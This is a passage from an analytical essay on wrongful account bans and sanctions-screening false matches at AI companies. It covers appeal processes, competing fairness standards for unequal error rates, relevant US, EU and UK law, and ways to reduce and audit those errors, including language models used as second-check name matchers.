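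The same article describes a wave of account closures that users reported in early November 2026. Many of the accounts had reportedly been used to resell access or share a subscription, but some users said they had done neither. The reports also mention accounts from countries where subscriptions are cheap, such as Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt. Foreigners buy subscriptions there to save money, which may look suspicious to OpenAI. If OpenAI did treat those countries as a warning sign, honest subscribers in Istanbul or Cairo would be more likely to be wrongly blocked than those in Paris.

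No one has confirmed the reported closures of OpenAI accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) called the reports unverified and said some people had lost their saved chats. According to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, OpenAI's support account repeated the usual appeal instructions without giving a cause or the number of accounts affected.

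Google's mistake involved one person but became far better known. On 28 November 2026 a developer called Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, its coding tool. Millions of people saw the post, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised a fix. Noah had his account back within a day, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed software that looks for hijacked accounts, not anything Noah had done with its AI.

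Google is extending text-message verification so that more people can recover suspended accounts themselves. That should work well for suspected hijacking, where Google only needs to confirm that the right person is using the account. It wouldn't help if a classifier has mistaken someone's code for an attack, because a text message shows only who controls the phone.

Google also said that a user who misuses Gemini or Antigravity normally gets a warning first and then loses access only to that service. This limits the damage from a mistaken misuse flag, because the user keeps their email and photos. A mistaken hijacking alert can still lock someone out of their whole Google account. As Sharma points out, most people in Noah's position have only an appeal form.

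OpenAI's June fix and Google's reversal both happened quickly, but probably not mainly because of individual appeals. OpenAI found a fault that affected many accounts at once, and Noah had an audience. A false match is less likely to get either kind of attention because it affects scattered individuals and looks like an ordinary refusal.

### Why companies explain so little

OpenAI's staff decline to discuss individual cases on the public forum because doing so would expose personal information. That is a good reason, but it doesn't apply to a private email to the account's owner.

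A stronger reason for saying little is that explanations can help abusers. Anthropic says in its stock market filing that some users may get around its safeguards or return under new accounts. A fraudster who learns that a shared payment card led to the block will use a different card next time. Neither company gives this reason on its appeal page, but it is the obvious one, and it resembles the US government's case for keeping its watchlist secret.

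The risk of evasion justifies hiding how the company detected something, but not what the user is accused of. OpenAI could tell a developer that it closed the account over a data-export script from 3 August, without revealing which classifier flagged it or at what score, and the developer could then answer the accusation. Someone running many accounts could still compare the notices and work out which activities go unnoticed, so a company could reasonably give organised resellers less detail than a first-time offender with a long ordinary history.

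The argument for keeping the reason for a block secret is weakest for a false match on OFAC's public list, because telling Khalil that his name resembled Umar Khaleel's would reveal almost nothing.

After a backlash, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). These notices show attackers where the limit lies, but they also let honest users rephrase the question or object before repeated flags lead to a ban.

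### How the appeals compare with airport and sanctions redress

The table applies the tests used for travel and sanctions schemes to the appeals that OpenAI and Anthropic describe.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually, by email | Yes, at login |
| Reasons | Sometimes, often in general terms | Sometimes, often in general terms |
| Independent review | Only in court or arbitration | Not within the company's process |
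| Deadline | None published | None published |
| Lasting correction | No promise | No promise |
| Reaches other companies | No | No |

AI users do better than most travellers on the first test. Someone whose account has been closed knows that a decision was made and by whom, while a traveller who is searched on every trip may never learn whether a list is responsible. But travellers can get a redress number, which helps make a correction last, and neither AI company offers an equivalent. If Khalil wins his appeal and then opens a second account for his business, the published procedures include no assurance that the earlier decision will protect it.

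A falsely matched borrower in the United States has better protection on deadlines than a blocked AI user, because a credit reporting agency has to investigate within 30 to 45 days. The difference matters most to people who use the AI service for work. The security researcher's 11 days without an account would annoy someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes, but a freelancer could lose a client in that time.

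Independent review would be harder to copy. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between social media companies and their users in the EU. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of its cases about account suspensions, the companies were unable or unwilling to hand over the content it needed to judge the decision. With a chatbot, the evidence is usually a private conversation. An outside reviewer would need the user's consent to read it, and the company would have to say which messages it had relied on.

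## When is an unequal error rate unfair or unlawful?

Even if an outside reviewer got access to the evidence and found that Anthropic wrongly bans Arabic speakers twice as often as English speakers, the reviewer would still need a standard for deciding whether that gap is unfair. There are at least four possible standards, and they conflict. A court would ask the narrower question of whether any law covers chatbot accounts and unintended gaps in error rates.

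### Four standards

Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), proposed a test called equalized odds, which a system passes if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless people and catches the same share of true targets in every group. They argued that this puts the burden of bad predictions on the company, which can respond by improving them. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) also points out that a system that made no mistakes would always pass, even if true targets were more common in one group. The same system could fail a rule that required it to flag the same share of people in every group.

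*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) both reject equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. They argue that a score should mean the same for everyone. If 60% of English speakers with a certain score have broken the rules, that score should also correspond to a 60% rate among Arabic speakers, and the company should apply the same threshold to both groups.

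Critics mainly object that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless Turkish speakers, a rate of 1%. The company then signs up 10,000 more, who ask only about recipes and are never flagged. The rate falls to 0.5%, but the same 100 people are still wrongly flagged. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that making predictions worse can also lower a group's rate. *Fairness in machine learning* adds that a person's risk of being wrongly flagged depends on the evidence about them and the threshold, so a high rate for the group doesn't prove that any member faced an unfair risk.

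OFAC can fine a company for serving a listed person even if the company didn't know the person was listed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's review, *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, describes this rule, known as strict liability, as the main one in US sanctions law. It gives companies a reason to flag too many people, though they rarely defend doing so in public. The closest thing to a public defence came from the Treasury, which once answered complaints about credit reports by saying that its list was worth the mistakes because it cut off money for terrorism.

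Suppose turning away a harmless customer costs a company $100, and serving a listed person costs it a $300,000 fine. The company then saves money on average by refusing anyone whose chance of being a true match is above about 1 in 3,000. If it also had to cover a $900 loss to each customer it wrongly refused, that threshold would rise to about 1 in 300. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the customer's loss counts.

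Real penalties are often far smaller. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Remedial actions can mitigate penalties for sanctions violations* describes a company that paid $72,230 over 152 transactions, or about $475 each. Some of the transactions were for customers who had said they were in Iran or Cuba. At $475, the company in the example would gain from a refusal only if the chance of a true match were above 17%. But no company can count on a settlement like that. In another case, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$11.8 million penalty for years-long sanctions violations* gives the legal maximum as $5.2 billion. OFAC encourages companies to fit their checks to their risks, which is different from refusing everyone with a similar name. With a misuse classifier, a miss may lead to a cyberattack on someone else, and that harm is harder to put a dollar value on.

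The remaining standard accepts unequal errors if the company corrects them quickly and pays for them. The closest source is Husovec's *Fair Moderation Process* (2024), a chapter on the EU's rules for online platforms. He approves of the rules' incentives, under which platforms that decide wrongly can face outside complaints and have to reimburse the cost. He also sees some merit in stronger procedures for severe decisions such as closing an account. He doesn't discuss gaps between groups, so applying his view to them goes beyond what the chapter covers.

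Compensation reaches only people who appeal and win. Suppose a company wrongly bans 300 people in one group and 100 in another, and fully compensates everyone whose appeal succeeds. If 10% of those wrongly banned in the first group and 25% in the second succeed, 270 people in the first group and 75 in the second are left with a loss. The ratio between the groups has grown from 3:1 to 3.6:1.

### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

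Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that a company usually can't satisfy both of the first two standards, at least when "a flag means the same" is taken as equal precision. Four quantities are tied together for any system that flags people:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the share of true targets in the group, and the miss rate is the share of those targets that the system fails to flag. The formula follows from counting. Suppose a system has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 10% in both of these groups:

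| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True targets | 1,000 (1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| True targets flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless people flagged | 900 | 90 |
| All harmless people | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| False positive rate | 0.91% | 0.09% |

At a precision of 50%, there is one wrong flag for every correct one. Group A has ten times as many targets as group B, so it gets ten times as many wrong flags, spread over about the same number of harmless people. If the company flagged harmless people in B at A's rate, it would flag about 908 of them instead of 90, and its precision in B would fall to 9%.

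Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the score had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in reoffending rates alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

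Companies can equalise false positive rates by setting different thresholds, but this may only hurt the group with the lower rate. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a single threshold produces a false positive rate of 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, although precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%). Lowering B's threshold raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, while A's rate does not change. The share of B's true targets that the system misses falls from 52.6% to 26.6%, but it wrongly flags nearly three times as many harmless people in B. By Chouldechova's formula, precision in B falls to about 54%.

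### When true targets are a few per million

The formula still holds for sanctions screening, but the conflict matters much less there. Suppose five users per million in one group are on a list and one per million in the other. If precision is 50% and the miss rate is 10% for both groups, the false positive rates are 4.5 and 0.9 per million, a gap of fewer than four people per million. At a precision of 1%, closer to what Persona's chief executive reported, the rates are about 446 and 89 per million. The unavoidable gap therefore shrinks as a company's matching improves.

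In name matching, software that fails one of the two standards usually fails the other. Suppose again that the software wrongly flags 20,000 of a million harmless users in one group and 1,000 of a million in another, and that each group also has ten listed users, nine of whom it finds. Its precision is then 0.045% in the first group and 0.9% in the second. A flag in the first group is about one-twentieth as likely to be right, and harmless people there are 20 times as likely to get one. Both groups have the same share of true targets, so Chouldechova's formula can't be used to justify the gap.

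A company could defend a 20-to-1 gap by showing that the first group contained about 20 times as many listed people, but it would seldom have enough cases to show this. If it found five listed users, four in one group and one in the other, that would be weak evidence that the groups' true rates differ, because two equally sized groups with the same true rate would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. The false positive rate, however, is easy to estimate, since nearly everyone flagged is harmless.

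Misuse is more common than being on a sanctions list, so the conflict can be real for misuse classifiers. If 1% of one language's users and 0.1% of another's run scams, a company has to choose which standard to break. But the company estimates those percentages with its own classifiers and reviewers. If they misread harmless Arabic messages as violations, the company will overestimate how many Arabic speakers break the rules, and the inflated estimate will seem to justify the extra flags.

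### US law

Strict liability for sanctions breaches applies to chatbot accounts. Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* lists actions against a cloud software provider, a virtual currency processor and an online money transmitter, and says that many of the companies involved hadn't known where their customers were. A chatbot subscription is also a service. However, a company is liable for serving people whom the law forbids it to serve. Strict liability doesn't require the company to refuse someone who merely shares a listed person's name, and it gives someone refused for that reason no claim against the company.

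Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Opening a paid account forms a contract, so the law should apply. The Supreme Court held in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) that the law protects people from discrimination based on their ancestry. In that case, a professor said his college had refused him tenure because he was Arab. The law doesn't cover discrimination based only on religion or country of origin.

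Section 1981 also requires intent. Under *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), plaintiffs have to show that the company would have acted differently if they were of another race. A claim against a reviewer who refused everyone with an Arabic name would meet that test, but a claim over a name-matching program that wrongly flags Arabs 20 times as often, because their names resemble entries on the list, probably would not. Omar Khalil probably couldn't use the law even against such a reviewer, because he lives in Lisbon.

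Some other US laws allow disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, whatever the company intended. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. The order makes federal investigations less likely, but it can't repeal the statutes or stop private lawsuits. It has little direct effect on chatbot accounts, because their users had no disparate-impact claim under any general federal law before it.

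The order has changed credit law. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to say that the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB had already stopped using such claims in its own enforcement. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act. Disparate-impact liability also still exists under housing law and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes.

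None of this applies to most chatbot users. The act covers business and consumer credit, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, and someone who pays $20 in advance isn't borrowing. A developer who is billed at the end of the month might be borrowing, since the act's definition of credit includes buying a service and paying later.

The separate right to dispute a credit report, which covers OFAC alerts from companies like TransUnion, doesn't apply when an AI company checks its own sign-ups. It is less clear whether the right applies when a vendor does the check. That may depend on whether the vendor supplies information about the person or only runs software for the client.

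### EU law

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires any hosting service that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms to give the user a clear and specific explanation. According to Husovec, the explanation must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied and why, any use of automation, and how to appeal. A vague email that cites "suspicious signals" would probably not meet these requirements. The company does not have to explain suspensions for bulk commercial spam or when it lacks the user's contact details.

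Scholars disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Hacker and colleagues objected that the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, answer that users also provide prompts, which the service stores for them. They conclude that ChatGPT is a hosting service for prompts and for GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish. In their view, it is also an online platform for public GPTs, but not yet for private chats, because it doesn't spread those to the public.

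The distinction matters because only platforms have to run a complaints system under Article 20 and take part in outside dispute settlement under Article 21. Article 20 also requires them to handle complaints without discrimination and to involve qualified staff. OpenAI includes ordinary ChatGPT in its report for 2025 and says users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. This weakens any later argument that its users have no such right.

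These rights fit a misuse ban better than a sanctions match. If OpenAI refuses Khalil because his name resembles Umar Khaleel's, the refusal isn't based on anything he has written or done, so Article 17 may not apply. He could still rely on Article 14, which requires providers to enforce their terms objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights.

The August 2026 designation of ChatGPT adds duties that concern groups as well as individuals. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess its service's systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. These rights include non-discrimination, so an unequal rate of wrongful bans could count as such a risk, but the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA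 Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for requiring OpenAI to assess the chat function anyway, as a related system. Anthropic has said that its EU audience is well below the 45 million users at which these duties start.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to AI companies of any size. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, but it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

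Much depends on how the decision affects the person. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million because its software had blocked drivers, who then couldn't earn through the app. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a case in which a Belgian politician sued Meta. The court found that secretly reducing the reach of his posts affected him significantly, given his job, but that deleting some of them did not. A freelancer who needs Claude for work has a better argument than someone who uses it for recipes, though even the freelancer doesn't earn money through Claude the way an Uber driver does through Uber.

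The word "solely" is another obstacle to challenging a ban, since OpenAI's staff typically review the violations behind it. An instant refusal at sign-up is a better candidate for a challenge, even if a vendor such as Persona calculates the score. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily.

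Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would weaken it from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft by member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but governments were still negotiating the text in late May 2026.

The Race Equality Directive of 2000 comes closest to addressing the gap in error rates. It bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, which should include a chatbot. The ban covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

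In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's highest court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere, because some people there had tampered with them. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges, but said the company would have to show that no less harmful measure would work and that the harm to residents wasn't out of proportion. An AI company could face the same questions about flagging thousands of harmless people to find one person on a sanctions list.

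However, the directive doesn't cover religion, and it excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. A 2017 ruling narrows it further. Jyske Finans, a Danish lender, asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identity documents because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and a few other countries. The court found no discrimination, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin. Someone whom Anthropic asked for documents because of a foreign birthplace or passport would have to overcome that ruling.

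### UK law

The Equality Act 2010 is broader. It covers services to the public in Great Britain, so it should reach chatbot accounts there, though a claimant might have to argue that a British court can hear a case against an American company. It defines race to include nationality as well as ethnic and national origins, and it protects religion separately. Closing accounts because their owners held Russian passports would be direct discrimination, which a company generally can't justify. The Act makes an exception for nationality rules required by British legislation, but an order from the US Commerce Department would probably not qualify.

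Unequal rates of false matches would more likely be indirect discrimination. As in the EU, the company can defend a neutral practice as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, and complying with sanctions is clearly a legitimate aim. The claimant doesn't have to explain what causes the gap. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), black and minority ethnic civil servants were less likely to pass a test required for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that showing the difference in results was enough to require the employer to justify the test. A user could therefore bring a claim without knowing how a misuse classifier works, but would still need figures showing that it treats one group worse.

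If a company proves that it didn't mean to discriminate, the court has to consider other remedies before it awards damages. It could, for example, declare the practice unlawful or order the company to change it.

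## What would reduce the unequal errors, and at what cost?

Most of the measures a company could take would reduce the number of harmless people flagged in every group but leave the ratio between groups about the same. People with commonly confused names would still gain the most, because they receive most of the wrong flags.

### Asking for another detail

Secure Flight's low error rate suggests that checking birth dates can prevent many errors, but the software also has to allow for small mistakes in the dates. In Huyut's test, half of the listed people had a small error in their birth date, such as a swapped day and month. A rule that accepted only identical dates missed 49% of the listed people. A rule that tolerated small errors missed none, after Huyut excluded 21 customers whose dates the test had generated wrongly. Both rules sent the same number of harmless people to an investigator.

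When a list entry has no birth date, the company needs another detail to compare, such as a birthplace or a father's name. In the earlier example with missing dates, 8,360 harmless people in group A and 79 in group B remained flagged after the birth-year check. If one more question cleared 95% of them, 418 people in group A and 4 in group B would remain flagged. The ratio would still be over 100 to 1, but nearly 8,000 more people in group A would get their accounts. The company would ask only people it had already flagged, so it would collect little extra data, but almost all of it would come from group A.

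Asking for a name in its original script would separate many Chinese people whose names look the same in pinyin. Of the 7,103 British and EU list entries that Huyut used, 5,090 included a name in a non-Latin script. Asking for the original script would not help Omar Khalil, because his name and Umar Khaleel's are written identically in Arabic.

A screening vendor could also start with the list entries that cause the most wrong hits. Persona's chief executive said that 20 entries cause more than 40% of his clients' wrong hits. If staff researched those 20 people by hand, and the extra details removed nine in ten of their wrong hits, the total would fall by at least 36%. This might also narrow the ratio, since it would most help people whose names trigger the most wrong hits.

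### Giving common names less weight

A match on a common name is weak evidence, and a company can calculate how weak. Suppose a customer has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a particular listed man, and the software recognises his name 90% of the time. If *f* is the share of harmless customers with a matching name, then

odds after the match = odds before × 0.9/*f*

If one harmless customer in 1,000 has a matching name, a match raises the chance that the customer is the listed man to only about 1 in 11,000. If one in a million does, a match raises it to about 1 in 12. A company that reviewed every customer whose chance was above 1 in 1,000 would review the rare name on the match alone. It would review the common name only if another detail also matched, such as the exact birth date, which would raise the chance to about one in two. Unlike most measures, this one should narrow the ratio,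 because communities with the least varied names benefit most.

If a company gives less weight to matches on common names, a listed man with a common name and no recorded birth date might never reach a reviewer, and OFAC could still fine the company for serving him. The name frequencies also have to come from the right population. Khalid Mehmood is rare in the United States but common in Pakistan, so a company that used American frequencies would treat a match as strong evidence against a customer in Lahore.

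Screening tools can also avoid loose matching by using known spellings of names. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) describes a matcher that compares first names only with first names and family names only with family names. It draws on 1.16 million known spellings, including more than 20 of Abd al-Karim in several scripts, so it can recognise an unusual spelling without accepting every name that differs by the same number of letters. OpenSanctions expected fewer false positives but gave no rates, either overall or by group.

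On 6 February 2023, a person under UK sanctions used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. According to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces British sanctions, the name on the passport differed from the listed name by two changed letters, one extra letter and a missing middle name. The letter changes were common in Russian names written in English, but the sanctions check raised no alert. The bank processed 24 payments worth about £77,000 and received a £160,000 penalty, half of what it would have paid had it not reported itself. Adding known spellings to the check would have caught this customer without lowering the match threshold for every Russian name.

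### A language model as a second check

A company could have a language model review the matches found by software that compares the letters in names, because the model can use what it has learned about names and places.

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested this idea in September 2025 with eight models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with an identical copy, a harmless variation, a similar but different name or address, and an unrelated one, making 2,756 comparisons per model. GPT-4o, which was not tested, wrote the variations and lookalikes, and the researchers reviewed them.

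The models scored each pair from 0 to 100. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models made 92% fewer false positives than the best standard fuzzy matching method, and the smaller ones made 80% fewer. Both groups found 11% more of the true matches than that method did. Most of the models' scores were close to 0 or 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed the results.

The main drawback is speed. The larger models needed about three minutes for 400 comparisons, which the fuzzy methods finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade that accepted identical pairs at once, used fuzzy matching to settle the other easy cases, and sent only the doubtful ones to a model. This took 45% less time with no loss of accuracy. A company couldn't use the cascade unchanged to screen people, because it would flag every harmless person named Khalid Mehmood before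 a model had checked his birth date.

The 92% does not show that the gap between groups would close. The researchers used names and addresses only from countries whose data they felt able to check: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They left out personal names, which have many transliterations, and warned that cleaning up text works less well for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian, the most common source languages on the list. Half of the pairs they tested were true matches, but in real screening probably fewer than one hit in 100 is.

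If a model dismissed 92% of the false matches in both of the groups used earlier, the ratio would stay at 20 to 1. If it dismissed only 70% in group A because it performed worse on those names, 6,000 false matches would remain in group A and 80 in group B, a ratio of 75 to 1. Even then, 14,000 people in group A would avoid a wrong flag.

### Later tests on people's names

Huyut's November 2026 test did use personal names. Three open models, which a bank can run on its own computers or on others in its country, decided alerts under a written policy. The date rule alone sent 24.4 harmless customers per 1,000 to an investigator, while the models sent 16.9, 7.0 and 0.6. But after Huyut corrected for wrongly generated dates, the models also dismissed 1.6–2.2% of the listed people, all of whom the date rule caught.

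One model mostly failed by treating small date errors as proof of a different person. Another often wrongly dismissed alerts even after finding that the name and date fitted. Huyut suggests using ordinary software to compare dates and a model only to compare names, but did not test this. Huyut pooled the results for harmless customers across name origins, but published the invented customers and all the models' answers, so someone could still work out whether people with Arabic names benefited as much as the rest.

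Smith and colleagues found a larger improvement on real list records that analysts had already compared. Their figures imply that the older rule-based matcher wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that belonged to different people or organisations, while GPT-4o wrongly matched about 4%. These were hard cases, because obviously different pairs had already been removed. The models' remaining mistakes were mostly missed matches. Some of these were between names in different scripts, though such pairs made up only 3.8% of the total.

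A model can also need a different threshold for each script. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, a small Qwen model recognised 35.1% of true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. Adjusting its threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. A small Gemma model made the opposite error, wrongly matching 75% of the pairs that named different people in Devanagari and 66% in Latin letters. With one threshold for all scripts, the first model would miss listed people and the second would flag harmless ones.

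### Do language models treat names as suspicious?

A second check could also introduce a new bias. In *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), seven models had to pick out the deposits on a bank statement that could be of foreign origin. The researchers changed only the sender's name. The models picked deposits from people with English names 15.7% of the time, Spanish and French names 46.4%, and Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts 92.4%. Writing the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the figure to 52.9%.

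The researchers then had each model rate its confidence and discarded every answer below the top rating. The gap between English and other names fell from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points, and for GPT-5.5 it disappeared. But on the wider set of mortgage questions, the filter made five of the seven models miss more transactions that belonged in the answer.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found far less bias. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients, changing only the names, which were associated with white, Black, Hispanic or Asian people. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. They did not test Arabic, Persian or Russian names as separate groups. Both findings can be true, because a name is irrelevant to scoring a CV, while a question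 about foreign origin gives a model a reason to use the name. Sanctions screening is closer to the question about deposits. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated people with Arab names as less compliant, but the differences were small and few were significant.

A company can limit the risk of unequal errors by controlling what the model reads. The model needs some evidence. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, a language model did worse than older methods until the researchers gave it relevant records. But OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* warns that a bank's internal notes on customers are full of opinion and can amplify bias. OpenSanctions relies mainly on official sources for its own lists. It has one model propose a decision and another look for reasons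 to distrust it, and a person settles any disagreement. It hasn't published accuracy figures for this arrangement.

### Remembering who has been cleared

The US government's Cleared List works only if travellers enter their redress number. An AI company could keep a similar list without a number, because the account already identifies the user. It would record that Khalil is not the man in Umar Khaleel's entry, and skip that pair in later checks unless Khalil's details or the entry changed.

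If a company rechecked its users after each of 50 list updates a year and kept no record of past decisions, 600 wrongly flagged people in group A could cause 30,000 reviews. With a record, they would cause 600. Each decision on record has to apply to one customer and one list entry. If it cleared the name, the next Omar Khalil to sign up would also pass, even if he were the man on the list.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, which could share a user's clearance from one company with the other if the user agreed. But Persona's chief executive said that the service comparing OpenAI's users with lists stores nothing. A shared clearance would require a lasting file of people who resemble sanctioned suspects, and a leak could harm those people.

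When a company clears a user flagged for misuse, the clearance should apply to that kind of work and expire after a set time. A developer whose data-export tool passes review in May could use it to steal records in June, so the company might give similar flags less weight for a few months but not ignore them.

### Limited access during a review

A company can also reduce the harm of a wrong flag by leaving part of the account open until someone has reviewed the flag. After a misuse flag, it could block only the function involved, such as running code, and leave ordinary chats and data export available. Most wrongly flagged freelancers would then avoid losing a client, but a real fraudster would keep some access for a few more days.

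Sanctions law leaves much less room for opening accounts before a review is finished. In the invented example of a million sign-ups, the check flagged 1,009 people, nine of whom were on a sanctions list. Opening all 1,009 accounts during the review would mean illegally serving those nine. At Bank of Scotland, a reviewer found on 20 February that the customer was on a sanctions list but mistakenly concluded that the UK had removed the name. The account stayed open for four more days and received £75,000. For a possible sanctions match, setting a deadline for the review would be safer than giving early access.

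### Reviewers who know the language

Reviewers who read a language well should dismiss more of the wrong flags, though it isn't yet clear from Meta's experience with Arabic dialects how many more. Languages with few cases are expensive to cover. If a reviewer can handle 80 cases in a shift and a company gets 24 Somali cases a day, one Somali speaker on each of three shifts would handle only eight cases, and each case would cost ten times as much as in a language that kept reviewers busy. A single shift would cut the cost by two-thirds, but some people would wait 16 hours or more. Giving them limited access in the meantime would make the wait easier.

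### An audit a provider could run

A provider could measure most of these gaps itself. To test the name check, it could sample common full names from each group in proportion to how many people have them, add birth dates and countries, and run these invented users through its sign-up system. Every hit would be a false match, because none of these users exist.

To test its misuse classifier, a company would submit the same harmless messages in several languages, with native speakers checking the translations. It should also include messages originally written in each language, because translations contain little dialect or local news.

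Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows how such a test can mislead. When applications were identical except for one detail, the models usually recognised a fairness test and ranked everyone equally, so test messages should look like ordinary traffic. In another version of the test, a large apparent gap vanished once both groups had the same applications.

A provider should also plant an error of known size and check whether the audit finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered a planted difference of 0.5 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.1 from zero. *AgentFairBench* (2026) also recovered a planted difference. Its results are a reason not to compare the highest and lowest of many groups without a correction, because chance alone will separate them.

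The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards, a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does.

| False positive rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 2% | about 450 |
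| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | about 7,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Comparing ten languages with English requires a stricter standard, which raises the 2,300 to about 3,900. Even 23,500 name checks would take only about seven minutes at the 18 milliseconds per check that Persona advertises.

Tests with invented users can't show how reviewers treat real ones, so the provider should also have new reviewers recheck a random sample of real flags and bans without seeing the user's name, country or the first decision. The provider doesn't know how many users in each group are harmless, but it can estimate the group's false positive rate by multiplying the share of the group it flagged by the proportion of those flags the reviewers find to be wrong. This estimate is close when few users break the rules.

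To distinguish a group in which 20% of flags are wrong from one in which 30% are wrong, the provider needs to review about 290 cases per group. Reviewing that many cases in English and in each of ten other languages would take about 530 hours at ten minutes a case. The provider could then publish each group's error rate and sample size, along with the smallest gap it could have detected.

### Objections to an audit

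Privacy is the most obvious objection to checking for unequal errors, but a company can test by name or language without knowing its users' ethnicity or religion. The name test uses invented users, and the company can identify a message's language from its text. Grouping real flags by name origin is harder because, as *AgentFairBench* notes, names are a coarse guide to ethnicity, and the labels could be misused for profiling. An outside auditor could reduce that risk by assigning the labels, reporting only totals and then deleting the labels.

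Companies may also worry that publishing false positive rates would help evaders. A scammer might infer from a low rate in Somali that the classifier misses many scams in that language. But a low rate can also mean that the classifier is accurate, and the company need not publish its thresholds or the share of scams it misses. OFSI disclosed more than this when it described the kinds of spelling change that got a sanctioned customer past Bank of Scotland's check, so that other firms could learn from them.

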